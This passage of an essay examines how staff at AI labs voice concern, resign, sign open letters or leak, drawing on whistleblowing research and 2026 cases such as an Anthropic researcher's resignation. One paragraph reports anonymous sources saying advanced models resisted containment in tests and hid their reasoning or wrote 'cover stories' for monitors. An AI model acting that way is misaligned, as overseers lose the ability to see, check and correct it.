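- **Information.** What staff may share freely, what needs approval and what they may never share, with realistic examples of each.
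- **Approval.** Who can say yes, how quickly they must answer, and a guarantee that the company will not punish anyone for relying on a written yes.
- **Channels.** Which apps and documents staff may use, and how long they must keep messages.
- **Mistakes.** How to report an accidental breach, and what protection a prompt report gives.
- **Changes.** When a new rule starts, with no punishment for earlier conduct that the old rule allowed.
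- **Accusations.** A written account of the alleged breach and a chance to answer it before any dismissal, except where someone must lose access immediately to prevent harm.

Requiring written approval before a document is shared would probably prevent the most disputes. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both said they had removed sensitive material before sharing documents. An author who thinks a document is harmless is badly placed to check it, and a company that objects only afterwards leaves the author with all the risk. If a second person had to approve the edited version, any later dispute would be about whether that person had made a mistake.

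The rule on mistakes could borrow from the FAA's waiver for people who promptly report inadvertent violations. Such a rule would cover a case like the email, as Wang describes it. A lab would still need to investigate, because a thief could also claim to have opened a file by accident.

Detailed rules work less well in emergencies. No company had been through an investigation like the one into Hugging Face, and anyone writing a rule in June could not have anticipated every question METR would ask in August. A lab could have a senior person on call to decide new cases within hours, then add each decision to the written examples. Slow approval would have been nearly as harmful as a ban, since METR and Redwood had only six days.

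Clarity is not enough, because a lab could write clear rules that forbid almost everything. In the message example, a known limit of 20 would silence the engineer more than the uncertain limit between 40 and 80 did. The rules also need to permit the conversations that make an outside evaluation useful. Evaluators should be able to interview staff without a manager present and leave the staff's names out of the report. An engineer could then mention the three-day tests without having to decide alone which documents to send.

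## When staff resign, leak or go public

An engineer who can't show the three-day tests to an outside evaluator can still object by resigning, leaking the test schedule, or staying at the lab and criticising it in public. People who have raised a concern and watched their managers ignore it may have more reason to leave or take the concern outside the lab than people who never spoke. Good internal channels may therefore not prevent resignations, leaks and public criticism, as companies often hope they will.

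### Whether voice replaces exit and leaks

Most people who report misconduct report it internally first. In a 2011 national survey by the Ethics Resource Center, a US nonprofit, 18% of employees who had reported misconduct took it outside the company at some point, and 84% of that group had tried an internal channel first. Among the successful SEC whistleblowers AIWI described, 75% had done the same.

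Only about 16% of people who report misconduct internally later go outside. Out of 1,000 people who report misconduct, 971 start inside, and about 151 of those later go outside. Those 151 people make up most of the roughly 180 who report externally. The survey covered every kind of misconduct, and the 16% figure could be quite different among engineers who object to a legal launch.

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Personal characteristics, the workplace and the type of wrongdoing were all more closely related to whether people said they would blow the whistle than to whether they did. A lab that asks its engineers whether they would use a new hotline could therefore overestimate the hotline's effect. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) complained that researchers had kept repeating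 the worry that stated intentions may not match behaviour since 2005 without examining it.

The same analysis suggested that features of the workplace may best predict who suffers retaliation. If so, the engineer can judge their risk better from how the lab treated its last dissenter than from their own seniority or record.

Older studies, cited in *Voice More and Stay Longer*, suggested that employees are less likely to quit if they can air their concerns. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, found that this depends on the manager. They collected data at two points in time from 136 restaurants, measuring the team's openness to change, managers' participation in decisions, and managers' access to the organisation's resources. Restaurants where employees spoke up more had lower turnover when each of these was high, and higher turnover when each was low.

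The study compared whole restaurants, so it can't show that the people who spoke up were the ones who left. Bad conditions could also cause both complaints and departures. Still, the result makes sense for a lab. A sympathetic head of testing who has no say over the launch date can listen to an engineer and change nothing, and the engineer may come away more certain that the lab will never fix the problem.

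People may also go quiet before they leave. Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008), in *Quitting Before Leaving*, found that employees detach psychologically from an organisation before they resign, and that this detachment makes them less likely to speak up. The two findings are consistent if people complain, see no change, stop complaining and then quit. A manager who takes an engineer's silence as acceptance of a launch could be surprised when the engineer resigns.

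### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic late on 8 September, Pacific time. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He told Axios that he had been at the company for four months and had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

It is unclear what Jacob Coxon had said inside Anthropic before he spoke publicly. The Axios interview mentions no internal complaint, and a former colleague quoted in *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026) called him a "normal researcher".

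An internal channel might not have helped Coxon. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. According to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he also wrote that the stakes were "well-understood" at Anthropic. By his account, Anthropic's leaders already knew about the danger and believed they had to keep going because nobody else would act responsibly.

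Coxon does not appear to have leaked anything. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent quoted in Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), pointed out that Coxon revealed no non-public information about either company's practices. The closest he came was writing that executives tone down their language for the press but "express fear privately", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Although this is not a trade secret, executives who see their private fears described to millions of people may share fewer of them with staff.

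According to paddo, the post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the warning was not new. paddo thinks it spread because people still working at the labs confirmed it. Forlini also points to the attack on Hugging Face and to public unease about data centres and jobs.

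The effect of this attention is less clear. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but paddo says Sanders was already drafting one. Amodei published an essay on pacing AI development four days after the resignation, then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But he rejected a halt to training, whereas Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also called for caution the day before Coxon's post, so Amodei may well have written something similar even if Coxon had not posted.

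### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan clearly on track to prevent it. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Neither he nor Hubinger resigned.

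A current employee can also tell outsiders what is wrong without passing on confidential information, which is a fifth outcome alongside voice, silence, exit and leaks. In Hirschman's terms, the critic is still a member and can keep arguing inside, while outsiders can now add pressure. Hubinger and Marks probably raised their concerns internally too, since warning Anthropic about such risks is part of their jobs.

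Anthropic does not seem to have punished them. Mills still described Hubinger as the company's alignment lead in late November. But this is a weak test of how much dissent Anthropic tolerates, because its chief executive agreed with most of what they said, and Hubinger had also written that the company was trying its best. An employee publicly calling a particular launch reckless would be a harder test.

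paddo borrows the term "preference cascade" for what happened after Coxon's post. People hide a view because they think few others share it, then reveal it once others do. Suppose that 100 employees share a worry, but each will voice it only after a certain number of colleagues have. The first needs nobody else to go first, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on. The first person speaks, the second follows, and eventually all 100 have spoken.

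Now suppose the second person needs two colleagues to speak first instead of one. The first person speaks and nobody follows. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this in 1978 to show that two groups with almost identical views can behave in opposite ways.

When colleagues don't respond to a resignation, as often happened before Coxon's, they may still agree with the person who resigned. One reason to have open discussion inside a lab is that one person speaking up could prompt others to do the same, and their concerns could reach the leaders before anyone has to resign. But a company that frightens one early speaker may also silence everyone who was waiting for that person to speak.

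### "Pacing the Frontier"

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

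*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood that day, with 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

The letter is only partly an example of dissent. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and both of their companies endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had also published research in June arguing that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development, so its leaders had heard the concern before July. The letter contained no confidential information.

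Some signatories went further in their comments. A Google employee wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". An Anthropic employee wrote that they had seen how the pace of AI pressures labs to cut corners on safety. Both made these criticisms publicly, under their own names, while still working at the companies.

Of the letter's 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) withheld their names from the public list. Some may simply value privacy, but the number is striking because the letter contained no requests to their employers and some of the industry's most senior people had signed it.

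A letter that so many people can sign also has to be mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" the risk. thezvi partly agreed but thought that stronger wording would have lost important signatures. The engineer with the short tests would face the same trade-off. A thousand colleagues might agree that labs should test carefully, but far fewer would know enough to sign a letter about one model's three-day schedule.

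An earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", was closer to dissent because its signatories asked their own employers to act. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged Google and OpenAI to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI.

The July letter's effect on policy is hard to isolate. Altman said the industry might have to pace AI development, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that the Hugging Face breach, disclosed a week before the letter, had badly shaken him. In early September, Trump administration officials were still resisting attempts to rein in AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The letter may have done more to show staff that their colleagues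 shared their worries. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate.

### The sources who spoke to Axios in November

More than two dozen people told Mills, without giving their names, about debates that had already taken place inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of these people worked outside the two companies.

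At least some employees had therefore spoken up, or heard colleagues do so, and still wanted outsiders to know. Several felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This resembles the restaurants where speaking up was associated with higher turnover because managers could not or would not change anything. But people who lose an internal argument may also go to the press to reopen it, even if their leaders listened carefully and had good reasons to disagree.

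Unlike Coxon, these sources probably disclosed confidential information. They said unreleased models had been hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Mills does not say which sources had permission to talk, so it is unclear how much of this was a leak. The published details would not help anyone copy a model, but they are too general for an outside expert to check.

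In response to the article, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work. The article can't have caused either step, because the companies had already taken them, but it did lead them to tell the public a little more about how safety work can delay their models.

### Whether bargaining power explains the candour

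Lab researchers may be able to speak freely because their employers need to keep them, whatever the rules on information. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that competition for talent pushed pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the companies let them post online much as they like. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety to keep top researchers.

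Pressure from staff seems to get results. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to work with states on AI laws instead of resisting them. OpenAI told Curi that it welcomed internal debate, but that what it saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policies.

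If bargaining power is the main explanation, staff at secretive labs should speak about as freely as staff at open ones. There is some evidence for this at OpenAI, which restricted employees to projects they were cleared for. Hundreds of them still signed the July letter, and some of its researchers criticised the company online.

thezvi relays a rough count of the share of staff who signed: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. All of these companies employ scarce researchers, so scarcity alone can't easily explain why Anthropic's rate was three times OpenAI's. Anthropic's broader internal access could be part of the reason, but so could its habit of hiring people who worry about AI, or the fact that its chief executive signed. The percentages are shaky because they rely on LinkedIn headcounts, which showed more Anthropic employees in July than the company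 reportedly had in November.

If bargaining power matters, people who are easier to replace should also be more cautious. The July list includes recruiters and sales staff as well as famous scientists, which counts slightly against the theory. But the employer had endorsed the letter, so signing it took little courage.

Power can also affect which route people take. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, suggested that older, longer-serving and more senior employees are more likely to have the power to use voice instead of exit. Hubinger, a team leader, stayed and criticised, while Coxon left after four months. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and Coxon had another kind of power, since a researcher whom several companies would hire can more easily resign on principle. *All powerful voice?* similarly argues that exit and loyalty depend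 on power as much as voice does.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three prominent researchers whom it accused of mishandling information, even though they were hard to replace. Bargaining power seems to protect staff better when they voice opinions than when they disclose information.

Bargaining power probably explains much of who dares to criticise a lab in public, while the rules on information determine how much those people know. An engineer on a chat product could have little power or information. Even researchers may lose their power. In a comment on the July letter, Anthropic's head of pretraining wrote that the models do more of the work every month. If labs come to need fewer researchers, those who relied on being irreplaceable will want written protections.

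An anonymous survey could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing researchers with staff whose jobs are easier to fill, at labs with different rules on access. If only the researchers spoke freely, and did so equally at every lab, bargaining power would be the better explanation.

### Whether fewer leaks would be an improvement

A company will see fewer leaks as progress, but the public may not, because a dangerous model could harm people who have no say in its launch. If a lab's leaders understand a danger and decide to accept it, further objections from staff may achieve nothing, and outsiders can't respond to a risk they don't know about. When Axios reported the warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, it called them "impossible to validate or appraise" but argued that members of Congress needed to hear them.

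Forlini criticised Coxon for posting warnings without emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring a danger. She thought a more specific post might already have led to change, but accepted that a vague one could make it easier for others to speak, since they would not feel obliged to prove everything.

Her criticism is hard for a dissenter to address, because the evidence people would need to check a warning is often confidential. If the engineer published the three-day schedule, a regulator would know exactly what to ask about, but the lab could fire the engineer for leaking.

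Leaking a model's weights, or the details of a test on biological weapons, could help someone cause the disaster the dissenter fears. Leaks can also reduce openness inside a company, as Amodei's leaked Slack post might have done at Anthropic. A confidential report to a regulator with technical staff would often be better than a leak to the press, because the regulator could examine the evidence without publishing it. This works only if the regulator has the power to act and the law protects the person who reports.

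Another reason the number of leaks is a poor measure of safety is that it can fall because managers are resolving concerns, because staff are afraid, or because fewer people know enough to leak anything. Google's Dragonfly project stayed largely secret for about eighteen months, while executives kept the privacy and security staff who might have objected out of the meetings.
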